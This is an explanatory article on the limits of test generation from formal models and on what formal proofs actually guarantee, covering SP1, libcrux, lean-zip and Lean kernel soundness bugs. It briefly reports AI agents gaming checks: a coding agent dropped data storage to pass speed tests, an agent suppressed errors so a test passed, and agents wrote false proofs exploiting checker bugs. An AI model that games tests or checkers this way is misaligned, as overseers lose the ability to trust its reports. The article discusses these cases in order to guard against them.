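ImandraX chooses inputs by region decomposition, which works roughly as follows:

1. The tool treats the input as an unknown and follows the function. At each `if`, it splits into two paths, one where the condition holds and one where it doesn't.
2. A solver checks whether all the conditions along a path can hold at once, and the tool drops any path where they can't.
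3. Each remaining path becomes a region, with its conditions and a formula for the output.
4. The solver picks an input that meets the conditions. The formal model's output for that input becomes the test's expected output.

Suppose a payment company charges a fee for each transfer, in whole dollars, and a language model has translated its code into this formal model:

```ocaml
let fee amount =
  if amount < 100 then 5
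  else if amount < 1000 then amount / 20
  else 40
```

The function has three regions:

| Region | Formula for the fee | Sample input | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 100 | 5 | 50 | 5 |
| 100 to 999 | amount / 20 | 200 | 10 |
| 1,000 and above | 40 | 2,000 | 40 |

Anyone could find these three regions by hand, but business rules are often much more complicated. Imandra shows one region from a formal model of how the Swiss exchange SIX matches orders. The region has eleven conditions on the waiting orders. Reversing only the last one changes the trading price from that of a waiting sell order to a reference price. A tester choosing examples by hand could easily miss that combination.

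The number of regions grows when functions call one another. One of Imandra's examples compares two dates by year, month, day, hour, minute and second. The dates can be equal, or they can first differ in any of the six fields, in either direction, which makes 13 cases. A second function ranks transactions by size and compares their dates only if size doesn't decide, so it has 14 regions. The user can tell ImandraX to treat the date comparison as a single step, which leaves two regions. Users can also add a side condition, such as x > 23, to see only the regions that satisfy it. Both settings make the list easier to read, but covering "every region" then means covering fewer cases.

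### A branch that no test reaches

The company's real code has a special case, because transfers of exactly $500 are free:

```python
def fee(amount):
    if amount == 500:
        return 0
    if amount < 100:
        return 5
    if amount < 1000:
        return amount // 20
    return 40
```

The translation dropped the first `if`. The tests at 50, 200 and 2,000 cover every region of the formal model, and the code passes all three. The report would show complete coverage, although the tests miss one of the code's four branches. At 500, the formal model gives 25 but the code gives 0.

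Lin and colleagues write that their tests cover "all possible behavioral regions of the system". In the fee example, the tests cover all regions of the formal model. They would also cover all regions of the system only if the translation had kept every branch of the system, and a user would want the tests to check whether it had.

Testing more amounts would catch some mistakes. Suppose the code said `amount <= 1000` where the formal model has `amount < 1000`. A transfer of $1,000 would then cost 50 in the code and 40 in the formal model. Tests on both sides of each boundary, at 99, 100, 999 and 1,000, would catch this mistake but not the free transfer, because the formal model has no boundary at 500.

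An ordinary coverage tool, which records the lines of the real program that run during testing, would report that `return 0` never ran. Adding one to any set of generated tests takes little effort, but it works only if the special case has its own line. If the program looked up fees in a table, the same line would run for every amount and the tool would report no untested lines.

### Tests that expect the wrong answer

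Even a perfect translation can produce misleading tests. Suppose the company's price list caps all fees at $40, but the programmer applied the cap only to transfers of $1,000 or more. A transfer of $900 then costs $45. The formal model copies the mistake, so a test at $900 expects $45, and the code passes. If a programmer later corrects the fee to $40, the test fails and makes the correction look like a fault.

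This is the oracle problem. A test needs a source for its expected outputs, and a source derived from the code repeats the code's mistakes. Imandra's date comparison may be an example. The function is named `dt_less_than`, and a comment describes it as checking whether one date is less than another, but it returns "true" when the dates are equal. A test generated for that region would expect "true". Whether this is a mistake depends on what the caller needs, which the formal model doesn't record.

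Lim and colleagues wrote a faulty stream library in which a second read runs past the end of the data. That read should report the 24 bytes that remained, but it reports 40. A faithful translation of the library also reports 40, so a similar test would pass unless something else detected the illegal read.

A crash or an illegal memory access is a sign of trouble in almost any program, so testers can recognise one without an expected output, and a memory checker can detect the illegal accesses. Logic bugs such as the missing fee cap rarely cause either, as Anthropic points out in its comparison of methods for finding logic bugs. To recognise those bugs, somebody has to know what the program should have done.

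Reading the regions can help here. A person who sees the three fee formulas side by side may notice that the fee is $49 for a $999 transfer but $40 for a $1,000 transfer, which they might miss when reading fifty passing tests.

### Running the tests on the formal model and on the code

Generated tests provide evidence about the code only when they run on the code. If someone runs them on the formal model, they pass automatically because the model produced the expected outputs. A failure there would reveal a problem in the software that generated the tests.

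Generated tests can take some work to run on the original program. In Lin and colleagues' discount example, the test generator defines its own Python classes for orders and customers. If the original program stores the customer type as text, someone has to write code to convert between the two, and that code can contain mistakes.

When a test fails on the code, the failure shows that the formal model and the code disagree at that input, but not which is wrong. For example, a test at 500 would expect a fee of 25 and get 0. Neither the test nor the formal model shows whether the free transfer is a promotion that the translation lost or a leftover that the programmer should have deleted, but the developer can find out from the price list.

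Approximations can also make correct code fail a test. CodeLogician can replace a sine with a finite sum. With three terms and an angle of 3 radians, that sum is 3 − 4.5 + 2.025 = 0.525, while the true sine is about 0.141. A correct program would fail a test whose expected output is 0.525, so developers have to check how accurate the approximation is over the range they test.

### When copying the old behaviour is the aim

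Developers sometimes want tests that record what the code does, even if the code is wrong. A regression test is meant to reveal any change in behaviour after someone edits a program. Tolmach and Klaus list regression testing among the uses that make formal models valuable even before anyone attempts a full proof.

The same applies when developers replace an old system. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes a move from Python to Rust for the main service through which customers reach Claude. Claude wrote a first version of the core in about a week, but checking it was harder, because users of live systems often rely on quirks that the test suite doesn't cover. The team therefore used the old Python service as the reference, and Claude agents found and fixed differences. The Rust version had to reproduce even quirks that would count as bugs in a new program.

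Tests can check a program against its requirements if the formal model comes from the requirements rather than the code. For example, the formal model of UBS's ranking rules came from a regulatory filing. Tests generated from it and run on the bank's software would compare the software with what the bank had told its regulator. A failed test could mean that either the software or the filing was wrong, but a programmer's mistake would not automatically become the expected answer.

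### Tests written from names and documentation

Language models can also write tests without a formal model. Like a formal model, these tests can record either what the code does or what it should do. Wang and colleagues found that language models sometimes copied a faulty program's mistakes into its specification. A test written from the same code could also contain those mistakes.

In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, a 2025 workshop paper, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues directed an agent to look for intended behaviour in function names, comments, type annotations and documentation. The agent wrote properties, which are general statements such as "hashes of different inputs should differ", and a testing tool then searched for inputs that violated them.

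That property exposed a bug in a tool for Amazon's cloud services. The function `item_hash` sorted a list with Python's `sort()` method, which rearranges the list but returns `None`, and then hashed `None` instead of the list. Every list therefore got the same hash. A test that took its expected output from the code would have recorded this hash as correct and passed.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the agent produced 984 bug reports on more than 100 popular Python packages. Maaz and colleagues selected 50 for review and judged 28 of them (56%) valid. Opus 4.1 also scored the reports, and 86% of those it ranked highest were valid.

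One wrong bug report concerned `easter()`, a function in the date library python-dateutil. The agent expected Easter to fall on a Sunday, but for some years in the Julian calendar the function returned another day. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the calendar systems differ. The agent's property came from common knowledge and seemed safe, but the maintainers had to decide what the function should do.

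These results show that language models can write tests of intended behaviour that find real bugs, though the tests also raise many false alarms. They don't show how often the agent's tests accepted a bug as correct behaviour, since the reviewers examined only reports of failures. The agent could make that mistake because, after a failure, it considers whether it has found a bug or needs to adjust the test, and a wrong adjustment would make the test accept the bug. Reflection also helped in at least one run, where a test had passed only because the agent had wrapped it in code that suppressed errors. When the agent removed the wrapping, the test failed and revealed a bug.

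### Planting faults to measure a test suite

Developers can measure how much a set of tests would notice by planting faults in the program and counting how many make a test fail. This is called mutation testing. The table applies it to the company's Python code and the three tests at 50, 200 and 2,000:

| Planted change | Result |
|---|---|
| Return 6 instead of 5 | The test at 50 fails |
| Divide by 10 instead of 20 | The test at 200 fails |
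| Return 41 instead of 40 | The test at 2,000 fails |
| `amount <= 1000` instead of `amount < 1000` | All tests pass; only a test at 1,000 would fail |
| Return 1 instead of 0 for a transfer of 500 | All tests pass; only a test at 500 would fail |
| `amount <= 100` instead of `amount < 100` | No test can fail, because the fee at 100 is 5 either way |

The last change doesn't alter the program's behaviour, so it shouldn't count. The tests catch three of the other five. The change at 500 is useful because it leads the developer to the branch that the translation dropped. Planting faults in the formal model would not reveal that branch, because the model doesn't contain it. After adding a test at 1,000, a developer could catch all the relevant changes in the model and still have no test at 500.

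A high score for catching planted faults shows that the tests detect changes to the program, but it doesn't show that the original program was right. The test that expects a fee of 45 on $900 would help catch planted faults, but it would also fail if someone added the missing cap.

In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) use the same idea to judge proofs. They had Opus 5.5 agents copy functions of CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, into Lean. The agents run each copy and the real Python side by side on at least 50,000 inputs before trying to prove anything. In an early attempt, more than half of the reviewed functions failed because their proofs were valid but established too little.

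The reviewing agent now checks whether a broken version of the function could satisfy the same statement. For a function that counts the numbers in a range, one statement was "if it returns, the answer is at least 0". Three broken versions satisfy it: one that always crashes, one that returns 0 for very large numbers, and one that is off by one when counting down. The statement "it always returns the right count" rules out all three. In one file of 142 functions, the number accepted rose from none in the first review to 135 in the fifth.

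Andrews and Zhang also run every accepted statement on real Python, which caught several proofs that were valid but wrong about Python. In one case, the Lean copy of a function that writes JSON was written as if memory requests always succeed. Thousands of earlier test inputs hadn't exposed this assumption, because testing covers only the situations somebody thought to create.

### Seven bugs in a Python interpreter

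In Anthropic's October 2026 study of formal verification, researchers compared random testing with proof by planting seven bugs in a Python interpreter written in Rust. The proof caught all seven, including five that random testing missed.

The result fits what each method does. Random testing finds a bug only if it draws an input that triggers it. A proof has to cover every input, so if a planted bug violates the specification for any input, no valid proof of the changed program exists.

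Seven bugs are too few for a precise estimate. A method that missed a third of such bugs would still catch all seven about 6% of the time. The result also depends on the specification, so it doesn't show whether the proof would catch a mistake in behaviour that the specification leaves out or describes wrongly.

Random testing of a Python interpreter provided evidence about its specification. According to OpenNET, the interpreter handles a subset of Python and has been proved, in the verifier Verus, to conform to a formal description of CPython's behavior. The team also ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both the interpreter and CPython. The results matched for 99.95% of them and differed for roughly 850, which OpenNET reports were known edge cases. The proof could not have exposed these differences, because it compares the interpreter with the formal description, not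 with CPython itself.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that a similar test, fuzzing a verified version of zlib, revealed a buffer overflow outside the proved program, in the runtime software that Lean programs need to run. The planted-bug result is therefore a good reason to prefer a proof for the behaviour a specification covers, but not a reason to stop testing.

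### A faster database that stored nothing

Faulty software can pass its tests especially easily when the agent writing it is rewarded for something other than correctness. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by abandoning the requirement to store data. The resulting database was useless but still passed its tests.

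A test can miss this if it writes a record and immediately reads it back. A database that keeps the record only in memory returns it correctly, and faster than one that first writes it to disk. The loss becomes visible only if the test stops the database and restarts it.

Generating tests from a formal model wouldn't necessarily help. A natural formal model of a database is a table that maps each key to a value, with one action for writing and one for reading. It has no disk and no restart, so none of its regions describes a restart. The generated tests would cover the whole model, and the useless version would still pass them. If the model included a restart that clears the memory and keeps the disk, the tool could generate the missing test.

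Planting a fault would have revealed the weakness beforehand. If developers delete the step that writes to disk and all the tests still pass, the tests don't check storage. The developers can then add a test that includes a restart before they let an agent optimize the code.

Lorica contrasts the database with lean-zip, Kim Morrison's Lean version of zlib. Agents repeatedly changed lean-zip to make it faster, and after every change Lean rechecked the proof that decompression returns the original data. In one published benchmark, it compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds, while a Rust version took 5.77 seconds, though other libraries were faster than both. An agent could not have gained speed by discarding data, because the proof would have failed. The database needed an equally explicit requirement, such as "after a restart, every record that the database confirmed is still there". With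 that requirement, either a proof or a well-chosen test could have stopped the agent.

### Trying the tests on bugs that developers have fixed

None of these studies measures how often tests generated from a translated formal model detect a bug and how often they record it as correct. Researchers could find out from the history of real projects. They would collect bugs that developers have confirmed and fixed, have a language model translate the version before each fix, and generate tests from the result. Running each test on the code before and after the fix gives four possible outcomes:

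| Before the fix | After the fix | What the test did |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | Detected the bug |
| Passes | Fails | Recorded the bug as correct |
| Passes | Passes | Did not touch the bug |
| Fails | Fails | Disagreed with the code for another reason |

The researchers would repeat this with formal models written from the documentation alone, and from the documentation and code together. For comparison, a language model would write tests directly, and a fuzzer would run at the same cost. People would investigate the tests in the last row, which may come from translation errors, wrong expectations or unfixed bugs. The bugs used in the study should be newer than the language model's training data, so that it cannot recall the fixes.

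If tests generated from translated code mostly recorded its bugs as expected behavior, developers should use them to detect later changes and get expected outputs from another source to check whether the program is correct. If using the documentation helped the tests detect many more bugs without raising too many false alarms, tools like CodeLogician should take expected outputs from the documentation by default. If tests that a language model wrote directly did just as well, developers who only want tests would have little reason to build a formal model.

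## What else has to be trusted: checker, compiler, libraries and machine

A proof may not hold for the running program even if the formal model is faithful and the goal is good, because something in the trusted base may be wrong. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, Ethereum Foundation, 2026) lists one project's trusted base and examines what the proofs covered.

SP1 Hypercube executes programs compiled for RISC-V and produces a cryptographic proof that it executed them correctly. For each instruction it has a set of equations, called constraints, which the recorded values of a run must satisfy. In October 2025 its developer, Succinct Labs, announced that it and the company Nethermind had used Lean to verify the constraints for 62 instructions. Those results depend on the following parts:

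| Trusted part | What an error in it would do |
|---|---|
| Lean's logic and kernel | Lean could accept a proof of a false theorem |
| The description of RISC-V, written in Sail | SP1 would match the description but not RISC-V |
| The tools that extract SP1's constraints and the Sail description into Lean | The theorem would be about constraints that SP1 doesn't use, or about the wrong processor |
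| Later processing, such as compilation | The running system could differ from what Lean analysed |
| Axioms | A false axiom could make every theorem provable |
| Theorem statements and their assumptions | The theorem would be true but cover less than readers expect |

Lean also has an elaborator, which translates what people write into the kernel's simpler language. An elaborator error cannot make the kernel accept a false statement, but the kernel might check a valid proof of a different statement from the one on the page. People who run a program in Lean itself also have to trust Lean's runtime, the supporting software that handles memory and files.

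### Four axioms and a jump to an odd address

The SP1 proofs use four axioms. One is that SP1's optional memory protection is off. With it on, SP1 can execute instructions without checking that they belong to the loaded program, so the theorems don't apply. Another switches off an interface that SP1 doesn't need. The other two state that a memory permission check always succeeds. This follows from the RISC-V specification for a system like SP1, but Lean hit its computation limit on a loop in the Sail description, so the team asserted the result instead of proving it.

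Each theorem also has its own assumptions, and an assumption in one theorem excluded the inputs that exposed a real fault. The RISC-V instruction JALR adds two numbers to get an address, sets the lowest bit of the sum to 0, and jumps there. If the sum is 1,001, the program should continue at 1,000. SP1 didn't clear the bit and only checked that the sum was a multiple of four, so it crashed on 1,001 when it tried to produce a proof. The JALR theorem assumed that the sum was a multiple of four, so it was true but did not cover this case.

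Gunton reports that the standard RISC-V compliance tests revealed the fault in SP1's JALR jump instruction. SP1 passed 62 of the 64 tests, and the other failure was an instruction it had never implemented. Compilers almost never produce the jumps that trigger the fault, but an attacker might use one to stop SP1 from producing proofs. Succinct fixed the fault in its next release.

Alex Hicks then audited the remaining theorems with the help of a language model. One theorem had contradictory assumptions, and four modeled two- and four-byte loads as one-byte loads. Others were unfinished or missing. By Gunton's count, 51 of the 62 instructions had complete and correct theorems.

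### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

An older study looked for faults in systems whose proofs were complete. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, reviewed and tested IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that keep copies of data on several computers. They found 16 bugs:

- Eleven were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk.
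- Three were in the verification tools.
- Two were in the specifications.

Verdi's shim layer, for example, assumed that one call to the operating system would return a client's whole request, so the server crashed when the network delivered a request in pieces. Chapar's shim layer accepted duplicate network packets, so an old update could overwrite a newer one. The theorems about the verified code remained true in both cases, but they relied on behaviour that the shim layers did not provide.

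Two of the tool bugs undermined the proofs themselves, because they could make IronFleet's verification framework report success for an incorrect program.

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for faults in the verified protocols and found none, while mature unverified systems had many. The parts that contained the bugs were typically only a few hundred lines long. A test kit aimed at those parts detected 13 of the 16 bugs. Three systems are too few to predict where the next verified system will fail. The team also focused on source code and specifications, so it may have missed faults in other trusted parts.

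Compilers have bugs too. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) built Csmith, which generates random C programs that each have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

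One version of the compiler GCC compiled a comparison incorrectly, so that 1 counted as greater than 255. A proof about the source code would correctly establish that the function containing the comparison returns 0, but the compiled function would return 1. Proofs about machine code avoid this problem because they start from the compiler's output.

CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof, also produced wrong code, but Yang and colleagues traced those bugs to unproved parts. They concluded that a verified compiler still needs testing. Its parser and libraries usually have to be trusted, as do the formal descriptions of C and the processor, which are complex and easy to get wrong.

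### A compression library and its runtime

The faults found in an April 2026 test of lean-zip, the Lean version of zlib, were also outside the proofs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a Claude agent ran 16 fuzzers on the library for about 19 hours. The experimenter had removed the theorems and documentation so that evidence of verification would not lead Claude to stop searching. In more than 105 million runs, Claude found no memory fault in lean-zip's own code.

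It did find that a 156-byte file could crash the program. ZIP files record how much data they contain, and the size recorded in this one was several exabytes. The part of lean-zip that reads ZIP files tried to reserve that much memory without first checking the file's size. None of lean-zip's theorems covered that part.

Claude also found a memory fault in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes. When n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest 64-bit number, the sum overflowed, as in the midpoint error, and wrapped around to 23, so the runtime reserved 23 bytes but let the program read far more data into them. The theorem that decompression restores the original data still holds for the Lean functions, but it does not guarantee the behaviour of a running program whose memory the runtime has corrupted. The Lean developers fixed the fault on 14 April, according to the Lean Language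 Reference's *Lean 4.29.1* (2026).

### Proofs that the build skipped

The company Cryspen develops libcrux, a partly verified cryptographic library in Rust. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) counts 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs, nine of them in unverified code. One of the nine, a byte-order error on some platforms, caused decryption failures in Signal.

The other four were in specifications and proofs. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026), which calls Cryspen "CE Labs", explains three of them. All three concern ML-KEM, a key-exchange standard meant to resist quantum computers. Its decompression step multiplies a number x by 3,329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. To round correctly, the formula should add half the divisor, 2ᵈ⁻¹, before dividing. The formal specification instead added 1,664, about half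 of 3,329, so for d = 1 and x = 0 it gave 832 instead of 0.

The Rust code was right, so a completed proof attempt would have exposed the mismatch. But the build was set to admit the relevant module, so it accepted the module's proofs without checking them. Another proof contained the claim that certain 12-bit numbers, which go up to 4,095, fit into a single bit. No checker had accepted that claim either, because the default build skipped slow modules. Cryspen's status page nevertheless listed both modules as verified.

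The fourth error, a wrong specification of multiplication, was more serious for the proofs because it made some axioms about vector instructions false. Kobeissi concludes that the proofs relying on those axioms are unsound.

Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, had written in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) that nobody had found bugs in the verified code. The ML-KEM errors refute the status page, but they don't refute Bhargavan's claim if "verified code" means the Rust code that users run, because that code gave the right answers. Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, offers cryptographic audits and was in open conflict with Cryspen, but readers can check the arithmetic and the build settings themselves.

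Bhargavan's record of HACL*, an older library, resembles the 2017 study's findings. Over nine years, its developers twice found errors in its specifications. Users more often found bugs in the roughly 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code that accompany the 135,000 lines generated from verified source.

### A false disproof that two checkers accepted

In July 2026 Lean's kernel accepted a false theorem, unlike the faults in SP1, lean-zip and libcrux, which did not involve the kernel. The Collatz conjecture is that if you start from any positive whole number and keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1, you always reach 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of it. Both the kernel and nanoda, an independent checker for Lean proofs, accepted the disproof. Brossard (2026) reports in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* that Lean's list of the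 axioms behind the proof revealed nothing suspicious.

A soundness bug is one that lets a checker accept false theorems. This one concerned definitions of new data types, which can have parameters that none of their fields use. While processing certain nested definitions, the kernel dropped these parameters before checking them, so a malformed expression there could go undetected. Kumar's proof derived a contradiction from such an expression and used it to obtain the disproof.

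nanoda did check that place, but it had an unrelated bug, and the hidden expression was one that this bug let through. Extracts from the Lean developers' account, posted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, add that nanoda's developers had fixed their bug only a week before the report about Lean. The Lean team had a fix ready an hour after that report.

In August, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) described another soundness bug, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found with the company's internal models. An OpenAI agent then wrote two false proofs that exploited it. nanoda rejected both, but it accepted a false proof based on a different kernel bug. A third fault was in the runtime, where a 32-bit counter could overflow and corrupt the kernel's memory. The developers also stopped using an old version of a library for large-number arithmetic, because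 its bugs could make Lean produce wrong results. Trusting a checker therefore means trusting its own code, its runtime and its libraries.

These bugs are unlikely to have invalidated many proofs written in good faith. The Collatz bug, for example, could be triggered only by sending a definition straight to the kernel, because Lean's normal front end would have rejected it. Brossard still advises organisations that use Lean for security-critical work to recheck their proofs with a corrected kernel. He argues that nobody should rely on proofs used as evidence for official security certification until they have been rechecked.

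Checker bugs matter more when an AI agent earns a reward for each accepted proof. Kleppmann's argument that hallucinated proofs do no harm fails if the agent can find invalid proofs that the checker accepts. After the Collatz case, de Moura commented that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels". *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* argues that training agents against a weak checker would teach them to defeat it, and that such agents might also deceive people.

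Lean has had more attention than most proof assistants, so its longer list of bugs doesn't show that it is less reliable. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

### Rechecking a proof from an untrusted author

Dafny has no small kernel like Lean's. According to Fonseca and colleagues, it relies on a second verifier, Boogie, and on the solver Z3, so an error in either could make Dafny wrongly report a program as verified. In presentation slides, Lean's developers call Dafny's trusted base "vast". They are promoting a rival tool, but the difference is real. The Collatz case shows that even a small kernel needs further checks.

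Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator for proofs whose authors may be dishonest. In an ordinary build, a Lean project can run its own programs in the same process as the kernel, where they can tamper with the result. Comparator exports the finished proof and checks it separately. It also compares the theorem with a trusted copy of the statement and rejects any axiom the user has not allowed.

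This blocks only some attacks. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists five soundness bugs and a possible sixth. Two of them, including the Collatz bug, could let a false proof pass comparator unless the user also ran an outside checker such as nanoda.

lean4lean, a checker written in Lean, shows why de Moura wants programmers to write second kernels independently. It had the Collatz bug too, because its developers had copied the design of that part from the official kernel. Mathematical proof about the checker can help as well. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes a project to prove parts of lean4lean correct, which exposed an earlier soundness bug. But even independent checkers offer less protection against an attacker than against accidents. Two unrelated bugs would rarely affect the same honest proof, whereas an attacker who knows both can build a proof around them, as Kumar's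 did. Users should therefore keep every checker up to date.

Lean can also list every axiom that a theorem depends on, including the placeholder `sorry`, which marks an unfinished step. Checking SP1's proofs this way would have flagged the unfinished theorems. The same check exposes a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). That proof used a function that extracts part of a text. If the requested position was far beyond the end, Lean's logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled function returned the whole text. The `native_decide` command lets a proof use results from compiled code, so the two answers together gave a contradiction. The kernel was not at fault. The command adds an axiom that makes the compiler part of the trusted base, and that axiom appears in the list.

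The list would not have revealed the contradictory assumptions in SP1's theorem, because those are part of the statement, and it showed nothing wrong with the Collatz disproof.

### Testing the descriptions of hardware

The compliance tests that exposed SP1's JALR fault take their expected results from the Sail description, so engineers can also use the tests to compare that description with real chips.

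Lean's developers did something similar for floating-point numbers. Before version 4.33.0, Lean programs could calculate with these numbers, but Lean's logic did not define the operations. Version 4.33.0 adds a definition, which the developers compared with the native implementation on cases from Berkeley TestFloat, an established test suite. Proofs about floating-point programs can now use this definition, so a correct proof could be misleading if the definition and the processor differ in a case that was not tested.

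Libraries that give programmers access to special processor instructions also need to be checked. Cryspen wrote formal specifications for parts of Rust's standard library, tested the library against them, and found bugs in its support for vector instructions.

### What a complete claim contains

Succinct and Nethermind's announcement said that they had verified "the correctness of the entire core" of SP1. It did list several assumptions, but Gunton found it misleading in significant ways. A more exact version might read as follows:

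- Property: if the recorded values for one of 51 listed instructions satisfy SP1's constraints, they describe the change that the Sail description of RISC-V prescribes.
- Artifact and version: the constraints come from a named version of SP1, and the Sail description and the proofs also have named versions.
- Assumptions: memory protection is off, jump targets are multiples of four, stores use permitted addresses, and SP1's lookup tables and its links between steps work correctly.
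- Trusted base: a named version of Lean's kernel, the tools that extract the constraints and the Sail description, the four axioms, and the software that turns the constraints into the running system.
- Not covered: the other 11 instructions, and whether SP1 can produce a proof for every correct run.

Nobody could have filled in the second entry from the published proofs, because they had no record of which version of SP1 the constraints came from. The version matters because a later change to SP1 can invalidate the claim while the proof stays the same. Gunton therefore recommends re-extracting the constraints and rechecking the proofs after every relevant change. The libcrux case suggests adding a record that the checker ran on every module, with no proofs admitted.

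A claim about a CodeLogician result would also have to name the language model that translated the code, describe any tests of the translation, and list the axioms about outside libraries. Readers could then see that the translation, for which SP1's developers used a fixed tool, is probably the weakest part.

### Replaying proofs and attacking matched libraries

Researchers could measure how often soundness bugs have let false proofs through by replaying published AI-written proofs on corrected kernels and on several independent checkers. They would have to investigate each rejection, since a checker may also reject a valid proof that exceeds a memory limit. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* announces a one-year wager about AI-generated Lean proofs, but a single false proof would show only that such proofs are possible, not how common they are.

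Researchers should study the other trusted parts by comparing verified software with unverified software that does the same job, such as lean-zip and zlib. Independent teams would attack both libraries with equal time and computing power, without seeing the proofs, and then trace each fault to the verified code, the specification, the connecting code, the compiler or the runtime. The lean-zip experiment came close to this, but it did not include a matching attack on zlib. Repeating the comparison across a few dozen pairs would show how many faults verification prevents overall and which trusted parts most need testing.
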